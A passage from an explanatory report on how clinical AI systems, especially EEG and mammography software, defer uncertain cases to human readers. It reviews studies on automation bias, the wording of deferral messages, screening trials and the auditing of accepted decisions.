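| Median delay | 0.60 seconds | 1.95 seconds |

The safeguards removed about three quarters of the false movements but more than tripled the delay, to nearly two seconds. That may be acceptable for opening a hand around a cup on a table, but not for catching a cup that is slipping.

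The classifier was wrong with high confidence on 7.4% of the stretches, and a confidence threshold at that level would not have rejected them. If the 7.4% and the 5.0% are measured over the same stretches, the vote must have removed some of these errors. Waiting for several outputs to agree can therefore catch a brief, confident mistake that a threshold would miss, but not one that lasts for several seconds.

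These figures do not show how the delay feels to someone who depends on the arm. The study included no one with an amputation, and the physical arm completed 12 of 15 bench trials. Shinde and colleagues describe an earlier EMG experiment by Robertson and colleagues in which people performed a virtual task in real time at different rejection rates. The researchers chose the threshold by usability rather than error rate on recordings. A similar test would suit EEG systems, because the threshold that looks best on recordings may make the system too slow to use.

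### Delay, effort and control

Users do not necessarily want the fastest system. *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers*, a review, reports that typing mistakes frustrated participants in its authors' experiments much more than slowness did. Although informal, this observation supports a fairly strict threshold. In the ALS trial, participants preferred dynamic stopping to the fixed method and liked the version with the language model best, although it was not significantly faster or more accurate than the version without one. The researchers had told them to expect the number of flashes to vary, so an unexplained pause might bother users more.

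Slowness still limits what people can do with a speller. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* cites a survey in which 59% of people with ALS said they would be satisfied with 10–14 correct characters a minute. With dynamic stopping, participants in the ALS trial selected about 3.4 characters a minute, including wrong ones, so users with scalp electrodes are already below that range and have no speed to give up for accuracy. Three people with implanted electrodes typed between 13.5 and 39.2 correct characters a minute, so a user with an implant could give up some speed for accuracy and still reach 10–14.

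Waiting also takes effort, because a P300 user has to keep attending to the flashes. Dynamic stopping cut the average number of flashes per character from 126 to about 56, which should be less tiring. But users with weak signals get the smallest reduction, since their selections more often reach the limit. In the email experiment, the healthy participants rated time pressure at 42.5 out of 100 on average, the highest of the six factors in the workload questionnaire. The experiment did not measure how tiring it would be to repeat rejected commands all day.

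Automatic cancellation can also undo something the user meant to do. If the detector cancels 5% of correct letters, someone who spells a 100-letter message correctly would see about five letters disappear. BCI, Decoded argues that the user needs a way to override an unwanted correction. For someone with few reliable movements, that could be a switch, a longer look at the letter, or a rule that the system never cancels the same letter twice.

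### Uncertain commands and clinicians

None of the live systems described here passed an uncertain command to a clinician. The spellers collected more EEG and eventually guessed, the email program let the user reject a target, and the error detectors reversed or damped the action automatically. In the stroke trial described earlier, therapists adjusted the threshold but did not decide the trials that fell below it. Others may have tried live deferral to a clinician, but these few studies do not measure how accurate or fast the clinician would be.

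A trial could measure this by giving users known words to spell and sending every uncertain letter to a caregiver or clinician. For a fair comparison, another speller would spend the same time collecting more EEG. Dynamic stopping needed an average of 14 seconds of flashing for a whole selection. If a person took ten seconds to answer, the speller could use that time for 40 more flashes, so the person would have to be right considerably more often than the speller would be after those flashes. A caregiver who knows the user might guess the word from its first letters, but a language model can also do that without the delay.

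## How clinicians decide when the system abstains

The simulations of clinical deferral described earlier used either a perfect expert or opinions that clinicians had recorded beforehand. Both methods assume that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would without the software. But a clinician who receives a deferred case knows that the software has processed it and withheld an answer. That could make them look more carefully, or they could take the abstention to mean that there is nothing to find.

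Designers withhold uncertain answers partly to prevent automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip checking the output themselves under a heavy mental load. An EEG reader could face such a load on a night when noisy recordings cause a fixed confidence cut-off to defer more segments than usual.

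### "The model defers to you"

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. About three quarters were physicians, and nearly all the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. In an online survey, the clinicians judged cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and some patients have several of these at once or none.

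For each patient, participants saw the medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They rated the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100 and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses.

An AI model made 135 predictions, one per cause. The researchers picked out 28 on which the model was right only 10% of the time. It was right on 91% of the other 107.

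Each clinician judged nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every AI prediction and 134 to see a version that hid 28 predictions, most of them wrong. The message "the model defers to you" replaced each hidden prediction. Before continuing, clinicians in this group had to confirm they understood this to mean that the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should decide for themselves.

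The table covers only the 28 conditions that the model mostly got wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False diagnoses when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses when it was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Unnecessary treatments when it was absent | 38% | 53% | 40% |

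Seeing the wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by ten percentage points, and hiding them restored eight of those points. Accuracy with the predictions hidden was not statistically significantly different from accuracy without AI. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners followed the wrong predictions most. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 51% and rose to 66% when the predictions were hidden, while physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% and rose to 63%.

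### More missed treatments

The clinicians' overall accuracy was almost the same with hidden predictions as with no AI, but they made different mistakes. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which was not statistically significant, and false diagnoses fell from 27% to 21%. Missed treatments rose by about a third (35%), which was significant, and unnecessary treatments did not fall to offset this.

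Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. Among 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, the diagnostic figures would mean seven more misses and six fewer false diagnoses. The earlier seizure example assigned a loss of 50 to a miss and 4 to a false alarm. With those values, the extra misses would add 350 units of loss, while the avoided false diagnoses would remove only 24.

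Jabbour and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had passed the question about its meaning.
- Conditions that come to mind easily can seem more likely, which psychologists call availability bias. A clinician who saw predictions for pneumonia and heart failure may have given less thought to COPD.
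- The message may have made the case seem harder and pushed clinicians from quick intuition to slow analysis, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

The last explanation seems the weakest. The average difficulty rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale, and slower thinking would not by itself explain why misses increased while false diagnoses decreased. The other two explanations predict that pattern but would need different remedies. If clinicians misread the message, clearer wording or more training could help. If the visible predictions drew their attention away from the hidden one, the software could hide all its predictions until the clinician has decided.

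The deferral message may not have caused the missed diagnoses. The cases without AI always came first, and no group continued without AI after the third case, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the survey could have contributed to any difference from the unaided cases. Comparing the two AI groups is fairer because participants were randomly assigned to them, and their rates of missed diagnoses were nearly the same, at 44% and 46%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that hiding wrong predictions prevents false diagnoses than that a deferral message causes missed ones.

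The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so 90% of the hidden predictions were wrong. Real confidence thresholds are much less selective. In the COVER experiment on sleep staging, for instance, the classifier was wrong on about 44% of the deferred epochs. The clinicians were wrong on 36% of the hidden conditions, which is far below the model's 90% but not much below 44%. With a realistic threshold, deferral might therefore prevent few errors.

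The survey differs from EEG reading in other ways too. No real patient depended on the answers, so clinicians might be more careful on a ward. The survey participants also had several kinds of evidence for each diagnosis, whereas an EEG reader often has little more than the signal that the software could not classify with confidence.

### Wildlife photographs

Telling people about a deferral had a better effect in an earlier experiment. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI system had deferred because of its confidence score, chosen so that the system's own answer was right on exactly half. Participants saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message, and did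 not know that all 80 had been deferred.

| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer | About 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its answer | About 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from the researchers' reported averages. Telling people that the AI system had deferred raised their accuracy, but showing them its answer lowered it. The researchers think people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, but the study did not measure response times. Two wildlife experts who completed the same survey also did better when they knew about the deferral.

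Showing participants the AI's answer without mentioning the deferral raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Photographs that were difficult for the AI tended to be difficult for participants too. Most participants already agreed with the AI's correct answers, so seeing those answers could not help much, but on the photographs the AI got wrong, participants were close to guessing and easier to mislead. Participants also followed the AI more often when they were unsure of their own judgement.

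These figures give a rough idea of when hiding an answer is worthwhile. If a share w of the deferred answers is wrong, showing them lowers accuracy when

8.7w > 5.1(1 − w)

or when w is above 37%. The respiratory failure experiment gives almost the same result. There, showing the mostly wrong predictions instead of hiding them cost 8 points, and showing the mostly right ones gained 5 points over no AI, so the break-even share is 38%. The close match is probably a coincidence, and neither figure need apply to EEG. But a clinic could first measure how often its software is wrong on deferred cases, because hiding answers that are usually right could make its readers less accurate.

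The photographs also show why a reader's usual error rate can be misleading. Individual volunteers labelled ordinary Serengeti photographs correctly about 96% of the time, while the participants in this experiment were right on 58% of the deferred ones when they had no message. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had balanced the selection, but most of the gap must come from the deferred photographs being harder.

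Deferral seemed to increase misses only among the clinicians, which may be because they had to make three diagnoses per patient and often saw predictions for some but not others. The visible predictions could influence how they judged the rest. In the wildlife experiment, each photograph required only one answer, which the AI system either showed or withheld. The participants also differed in training, and the wildlife experiment mixed its four messages throughout the session instead of starting with the unaided cases.

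EEG reading can resemble either experiment. If a reader receives a single segment with no other output, the task resembles the experiment with photographs. But a sleep program that defers one epoch usually shows its labels for the neighboring epochs, and a seizure detector may show flags elsewhere in the recording. A reader who sees ten flagged seizures and one blank segment might well assume the blank one is less important.

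### Wrong advice that looks well supported

A system could also show the clinician its uncertain answer and the evidence for it, and let the clinician judge. Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied this kind of advice with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own.

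The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if at least one seemed to.

These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources were supportive, so the difference may partly reflect harder questions. The sources were also useful, because the model was right more often when they supported its answer. But an EEG system that defers a segment, adds "probably not a seizure" and shows three similar-looking examples could persuade a reader in the same way when it is wrong.

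Whether the physician or the AI gives an opinion first may matter less. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. In an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Neither result shows what physicians would do if the model abstained.

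### EEG readers with every output visible

In most controlled studies of EEG readers working with AI, the readers saw all of the AI's output. The largest described here, *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2020), randomly assigned 264 newborns to EEG monitoring with or without a seizure detector. The newborns were in eight neonatal intensive care units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. The detector continuously displayed the probability of a seizure and sounded an alarm when that probability passed 0.5.

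With the detector, staff recognised 66% of the hours that contained seizures, compared with 45% without it (95% confidence interval for the difference, 4 to 37 percentage points). The detector did not help them identify which babies had seizures. With it, they recognised 81% of those babies, compared with 89% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The detector had no output for "uncertain". The alarm stayed silent whether the seizure probability was 0.45 or 0.01, although staff who looked at the display could see the difference. A version that deferred to clinicians could have used a separate signal for mid-range probabilities, to prompt staff to read the EEG without sounding the seizure alarm. The trial cannot show whether staff would have responded to such a signal.

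In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), eight people with medical backgrounds who were not EEG experts sorted 100 EEG samples into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". They did the task once with AI and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. The AI showed them the probability of every class and a similar EEG sample from the training data.

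Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and the time per sample rose from 25 to 32 seconds. But the researchers had chosen samples on which experts largely agreed. This makes it easier to say which answers are correct but leaves out many of the ambiguous recordings that a threshold would defer.

The gain was less clear when experts disagreed about the right answer. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in the EEG. The scorers had AI suggestions either from the start or only after they had marked the recording themselves. For some recordings, they also saw confidence scores and explanations.

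The scorers agreed better with the hospital labels when they used the AI, which had been trained on those labels. To test whether it made them more accurate in general, the researchers built a consensus from the marks that the scorers and the hospital's expert had made without AI. It contained 76 arousals in two recordings. Without AI, the scorers missed an average of 25 of these and marked 56 events outside the consensus. After reviewing the AI's suggestions, they missed 12 or 13 but marked about 90 events outside it. Their combined score for both kinds of error stayed at 0.57 (1 would be perfect).

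One cause may be the software's low confidence threshold for suggesting an arousal, which was only 0.11. The developers set it low because they expected scorers to reject false suggestions more easily than they could find missed arousals. Scorers apparently accepted many of the false suggestions.

When scorers had already marked the recording themselves, confidence scores and explanations improved agreement with the hospital labels by about 30% compared with plain suggestions. But each version used a different patient's recording, so some of that improvement may have come from differences between the recordings. Most scorers preferred having the suggestions from the start, which was also faster.

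### Sleep technologists with uncertain epochs left blank

*An Optimized Framework for Processing Large-scale Polysomnographic Data Incorporating Expert Human Oversight* (Holm, Jouan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing deferral. The researchers used *aSAGA* (2023), a sleep-staging program that marks uncertain parts of the night as "gray areas", which appeared as blanks in the overview of the night. On a technologist's advice, they lowered the threshold because the original one had left too many blanks.

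Three sleep technologists each scored a set of recordings. In some, they checked every epoch of a standard automatic scoring, as they would in a clinic. In others, they checked only the gray areas and accepted the program's labels for the rest. Ten other technologists had already scored the same nights, so the researchers could measure agreement (1 is the maximum).

| | Technologist 1 | Technologist 2 | Technologist 3 (least experienced) |
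|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per night, full check | 30 | 37 | 111 |
| Minutes per night, gray areas only | 21 | 26 | 46 |
| Agreement for the whole night, full check | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Agreement for the whole night, gray areas only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Agreement in gray areas, full check | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Agreement in gray areas, gray areas only | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The three technologists each saved between about 9 minutes and over an hour per night. *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice* (2023) had argued for this kind of review because checking all of the automatic scoring can take about as long as scoring from scratch.

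The effect on the technologists' judgement is less clear. Two of the three agreed more with the other scorers in the gray areas when they knew these were uncertain, as one would expect if the blanks made them concentrate. But they scored only a few recordings with each method, and both the recordings and the automatic scorings differed between methods. With so few technologists, any of these differences could explain the improvement.

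The program also did not fully hide its answers. The suggested stage apparently remained visible when a technologist opened a blank epoch, and two of the three technologists worried that it had influenced their choice. They thus received both the deferral and the AI's answer, a combination that was hardly better than no message at all in the wildlife experiment.

In *Computer-Assisted Interpretation of the EEG Background Pattern*, Lodder, Askamp and van Putten (2014) had ten experienced readers judge 45 recordings by eye. The readers then compared their findings with a computer report and corrected its mistakes. This order keeps the report from influencing the first judgement, but it saves little reading because the person still reviews every recording.

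Recent work on EEG still treats how readers respond to AI output as an open question. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* recommends studying how less experienced readers make decisions when they rely on such systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* calls for prospective studies of reading time and the burden of false alerts. A trial that randomly showed or hid uncertain output would answer a narrower question on which every deferral system depends, namely how seeing that output affects EEG readers' decisions.

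### What to put in a hand-over message

Experiments have tested only two parts of a hand-over message directly, and neither experiment involved EEG:

- Mentioning the deferral helped people judge photographs. Clinicians who saw a deferral message were about as accurate overall as with no AI, but missed more treatments.
- Leaving out the uncertain answer improved accuracy on photographs when half of the answers were wrong, and in clinicians when nearly all of them were. It could reduce accuracy if most of the hidden answers were right.

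Other features are plausible but untested for deferred EEG:

- The message could explain that the software has neither found nor ruled out a seizure. Jabbour and colleagues recommend training clinicians to keep considering deferred conditions. All the clinicians who saw their deferral message had to pass the same question about it, so the experiment does not show whether the question helped.
- It could give the reason for the deferral, such as a loose electrode or an ambiguous pattern.
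- It could state how uncertain the software is. One of the sleep technologists asked for a percentage. With two classes, "60% sure" need not reveal which answer the software favours.
- It could open the recording with the surrounding minutes and all the channels, including any that the software did not use.
- It could ask for the reader's decision before revealing any of the software's output, including its labels for neighbouring segments.
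- For urgent cases, it could give a deadline and say what will happen if nobody responds, such as an alarm at the nurses' station.

A message with most of these features might read:

> The system gave no automatic result for 02:14–02:19 because the pattern was unclear, although the signal quality was good. A seizure may or may not be present. Automatic results for the rest of the night will appear after you review all channels and record your decision.

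Longer messages take more time to read, and a reader who receives forty a day may stop reading them. A hospital could compare two versions of the message by randomly assigning them to deferred segments from old recordings with known answers. The comparison should include some segments that the software got right and a group of readers who see no AI output. It should also count missed seizures separately, since overall accuracy could stay the same while misses rise.

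To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 39% to 46% in such a comparison, the hospital would need about 780 readings of seizure segments with each version, and more if the same people read many of them. Twenty readers could provide 780 readings by each reading 39 seizure segments per version, mixed with segments that contain no seizure.

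## Clinical systems already in use

Few of the experiments with clinicians took place during routine care. Breast screening offers evidence on a much larger scale because AI already sorts scans for hundreds of thousands of women. CoDoC was tested only on old mammograms, but the radiologists in the studies below used AI while deciding whom to recall for tests. Hospitals also use software to read EEG, although a specialist usually checks its output.

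### Labelling only the confident cases

In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists meet to decide whether to recall her. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied what happened when radiologists at 12 screening sites could add AI to this process. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023.

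The software, Vara MG, scores how suspicious each woman's scans look and sorts them in three ways:

- A model tuned to miss as few cancers as possible tags the least suspicious scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
- Another model, tuned to avoid false alarms, picks out the most suspicious scans. The radiologist first reads such a scan without help. If they judge it unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert shows them the suspicious area and asks them to reconsider.
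- All other scans get no label, so the radiologist reads them without the software's opinion.

Like the seizure detector described earlier, the software therefore needs much stronger evidence for one answer than for the other. The developers used older German scans to set the thresholds so that about 60% would get the "normal" tag and 1.5% would qualify for an alert. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

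| Software's reading | Share of women | What the radiologist sees | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | 59.4% | A "normal" tag | 16 seconds |
| Uncertain | 39.1% | No label | 30 seconds |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | An alert, but only after judging the scan unsuspicious | 99 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women, 3.7% with the software and 3.8% without. More than half of the extra cancers were at an early stage and had not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some of these might never have caused harm.

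The safety net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

### What PRAIM can show about deferral

Radiologists chose for each woman whether to use the software, which distorted the comparison. Some used it to read the scans already tagged "normal", then switched to their usual program for the rest, so women with cancer were more likely to end up in the group without AI. Before adjustment, the detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

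The researchers replaced their original analysis with one that gave most weight to radiologists who often worked both ways. They also tested the new method on an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could not rule out a sizeable remaining bias.

Even with perfect adjustment, PRAIM could measure only the combined effect of the tags, the alerts and the different viewing program. Every woman's scans still went to two radiologists, so the software did not decide any case by itself. No group of radiologists saw the software's opinion on the uncertain scans, so PRAIM cannot show whether leaving those scans unlabelled was better than labelling them.

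Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". That would have removed 57% of the reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the group without AI. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in that group, because only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group were found in scans tagged "normal".

This calculation counts only detected cancers. The minimum follow-up was 200 days, so a cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed might not appear in the data. Doctors may diagnose such a cancer later, between two screening rounds, as an interval cancer.

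### One reader or two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI and followed them for two years, long enough to count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

In a breast cancer screening study, two radiologists read every scan when AI was not used. With AI, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan, and the software marked suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this procedure found 29% more cancers at screening and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. Leaving aside extra discussion of difficult cases, this reduction means that nearly nine in ten scans had only one reader.

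| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction caused by AI, which the data don't establish. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. Fewer invasive interval cancers occurred with AI (75 compared with 89), but the researchers report this difference only descriptively.

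Women in MASAI were randomly assigned, so the trial is much stronger evidence than PRAIM that the AI procedure caused the improvement. However, the AI was used both to set the number of radiologists who read each scan and to mark the images, and MASAI cannot separate the two effects. A trial could separate them by adding a third group in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's marks.

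MASAI also assigns a second reader to the scans with the highest risk, not those on which the software is least certain. A scan that almost certainly shows cancer gets two readers, although a confidence threshold would let the software decide it alone. This makes sense when a missed cancer is much worse than an extra reading, but the trial did not test deferral by confidence. Because at least one radiologist read every scan, the trial also did not test what would happen if the software cleared some women by itself.

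### EEG software in hospitals

SCORE-AI is the best-known program for reading routine EEGs. It classifies a recording as normal or as having one or more of four kinds of abnormality, which differ in whether the activity suggests epilepsy and how widespread it is. *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy* (Ryvlin, Beniczky and colleagues, 2026) describes its development from 30,493 recordings labelled by 17 experts. Some of the researchers who wrote the paper helped create SCORE-AI.

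SCORE-AI was right on 85–92% of recordings, depending on the task. The tests included 9,785 routine EEGs from one hospital and EEGs from 104 patients in a different region, which were recorded with different equipment. Regulators in the US, the EU and Australia have approved a commercial version called autoSCORE, and in July 2026 its owner, Natus, added it to EEG software that hospitals already use (HospiMedica's *AI Tool Automates EEG Analysis and Flags Clinically Relevant Abnormalities* (2026)).

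These figures come from comparing the program's answers with expert or clinical diagnoses, not from observing what doctors did with them. Ryvlin and colleagues write that studies of the program in use will be essential to find out how it affects patients. The program has five categories and none is "uncertain", so it gives an ordinary label even to a recording it can barely classify, unless the hospital adds a threshold.

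*Rewiring the brain* reports that SCORE-AI had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 90%, compared with 93.3% and 73.3% for the consensus of three experts. These results suggest how accurately such a program would choose recordings to send to a neurologist. SCORE-AI's percentages correspond to 26 and 27 correct answers out of 30, so the test may have included only about 60 recordings.

Suppose a clinic records 1,000 EEGs, of which 200 contain the abnormality. At those rates, the software would flag 253 recordings, 80 of them wrongly, and clear 747. If the neurologist read only the flagged recordings, the workload would fall by three quarters, but 27 of the cleared recordings would contain the abnormality. If the experts read all 1,000, they would miss about 13 but wrongly flag 213. *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges* warns that false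 positives can lead to unnecessary treatment and missed abnormalities can delay further tests.

*The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* describes this kind of sorting as a possible future use. Patients could have their first EEG outside a hospital, software could screen it, and experts could assess the cases that need more attention. Programs like SCORE-AI seem best at recognising recordings without signs of epilepsy, so they would suit a "normal" tag like the one in PRAIM. A specialist still has to check and interpret the output and write the report, even when software has reduced a long recording to a summary (*Seminar in Epileptology*).

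### Seizure monitors at the bedside

In emergency departments and intensive care, staff often need an answer before a specialist can read the EEG. *From prehospital care to the emergency department* describes bedside systems that measure seizure burden, the share of time in which the software detects seizure activity. Most AI in clinical use supports a doctor's decision instead of making it.

Seizure burden is the percentage of a recording that the software classifies as seizure, though it can be mistaken for a confidence score. If the software detects a six-minute seizure with high confidence in an hour of recording, the burden is 10%. It is also 10% if the software's confidence stayed near the detection threshold for the whole hour and rose above it for a total of six minutes. A display that shows only the burden would not distinguish the first patient, who may need treatment, from the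 second, who may need a specialist to read the EEG.

The newborn trial described earlier did not test deferral either, because staff saw the detector's output for every hour. The small sleep study in which technologists checked only the uncertain parts of the recordings came closer to doing so, but it took place outside routine care.

### The case for keeping experts involved

In their letter to *Epilepsia*, *The indispensable human factor in EEG-based artificial intelligence*, Nascimento and Westover (2026) argue that EEG software will continue to depend on experts. Their main reason is "corner cases", such as a seizure with an unusual shape or a loose electrode that produces a rhythm resembling a seizure. Such recordings are rare, so the training data contains few of them, and a reader needs to reason from knowledge of how the brain and the equipment work.

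EEGs also contain many more patterns than current software covers. An earlier project listed 68 EEG findings that every neurology trainee should recognise, and current tools handle only a handful. Standard terms for intensive care describe more than 100 combinations of patterns, most of which have no large labelled dataset. More data could eventually close part of this gap, but EEG models typically learn from tens of thousands of recordings or fewer, and experts must label nearly all of them.

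Nascimento and Westover accept that there will never be enough specialists to meet worldwide demand for reading EEGs, and they expect people and AI to share the work rather than leave it all to experts. Westover co-founded and partly owns Beacon Biosignals, an EEG company that had no role in their letter.

Their argument supports keeping experts but does not show that a confidence threshold would send them the right cases. In the experiments described earlier, confidence was often about as high for unfamiliar brain activity as for familiar activity, so many corner cases might never reach an expert.

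Experts need practice, and Nascimento and Westover want them to train the next generation of EEG readers as software takes over more of the work. If trainees saw only the recordings that the software defers, they might never learn how much normal EEGs vary.

### Auditing the accepted cases

Errors in the decisions a system accepts stay hidden unless somebody checks a random sample of those decisions. Suppose a clinic expects 5% of its accepted EEG segments to have the wrong label. Each month, a specialist labels 200 randomly chosen accepted segments without seeing the software's labels. The clinic investigates if the software mislabeled at least 16 of them.

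| True error rate | Average number of errors in 200 | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 4% |
| 7.5% | 15 | 43% |
| 10% | 20 | 86% |
| 25% | 50 | Over 99.9% |

At 30 seconds per segment, the audit takes 100 minutes a month. It would almost certainly detect a fivefold rise in errors like the one in the earlier example, and would usually detect a doubling within the first month. The clinic would investigate unnecessarily about once every two years. These figures assume that the specialist is always right and that the segments are independent. Ten segments from one patient's night provide less information than ten from different patients, so the clinic should spread the sample over as many patients as possible.

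A monthly sample of 200 dismissed segments is far too small to catch rare but serious errors reliably. If one in 1,000 dismissed segments contains a missed seizure, the audit will find one only about every five months. The specialist would have to read about 3,000 segments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, since the number needed is roughly three divided by the error rate.

Auditing scans that software has tagged "normal" can require a large sample because cancers among them are rare. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 women whose scans had this tag, or about one in 5,800. An audit would need about 17,400 of these scans for a 95% chance of including at least one such cancer, and roughly 50,000 for a good chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. It would still find only cancers that radiologists can see.

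To find missed seizures, a clinic could also check how the software labelled seizures already known from video, nurses or relatives. This takes much less reading than a random sample, but it leaves out seizures without visible signs, which are among the main reasons to record an EEG. Checking only segments just above the confidence threshold would also save time, but it would miss the most confident errors.

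The auditor should not see the software's answer because of automation bias. In PRAIM, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 women with a "normal" tag when at least one of them used the software, and 0.23 when neither did. The difference could be due to chance, or the tag may have made them less careful, although they recalled slightly more of the tagged women when they used the software, which does not suggest carelessness.

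### Monitoring each site and patient group

If ten hospitals each ran the monthly audit of 200 segments, they would need about 17 hours of specialist time in total. Each month, there would be a 36% chance that at least one hospital would investigate unnecessarily. Raising the limit from 16 errors to 18 would reduce that chance to about 11%, but each hospital's audit would then detect a doubling of errors only 72% of the time.

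Pooling several months of data gives each group a larger sample but delays any warning. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a UK test of Google's software, recommends checking several measures over different periods. Two months of data from two screening services were not enough to tell whether the software was equally accurate for different groups of women.

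The researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points would require 150–200 cancers found at screening in each group, which they equate with 10,000–15,000 women. At the rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 women in their own data, it would require closer to 19,000–25,000 women. One screening service might need many years to screen that many women from a small ethnic group.

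### A threshold that no longer fitted

In the same UK study, the threshold was wrong from the day the software was installed. The researchers chose it using scans from around 2016, then ran the software at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024. The software read new scans alongside the radiologists but did not influence care.

At one screening service, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, it would have recalled 12.3%, compared with 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers made the threshold stricter, and the software's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, two percentage points above the human rate. At the second it fell only to 10%, more than five points above the human rate, when the researchers' target was two.

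The software scored a breast with cancer above one without in 98% of pairs in both the older and newer data. Its ranking stayed about as accurate despite eight years of changes in equipment, patients and radiologists' habits, but the old threshold no longer selected the right share of women.

The researchers noticed the problem quickly because a recall rate is available long before anyone knows which women have cancer. The rate is therefore useful for detecting too many recalls, but not very useful for detecting missed cancers. If the scores had shifted the other way, the software would have recalled fewer women, and a clinic might have mistaken this for an improvement. Recall rates and cancer rates also varied a lot from week to week, which would make a small shift hard to recognise.

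This problem was caught before the software could affect patients. An EEG clinic could copy the procedure by running new software for several weeks without using its results in care, while specialists read every recording as usual. The clinic could then set the threshold using its own patients' recordings and count the errors that the software would have accepted. It would still have to continue the audits afterwards.

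### What regulators require

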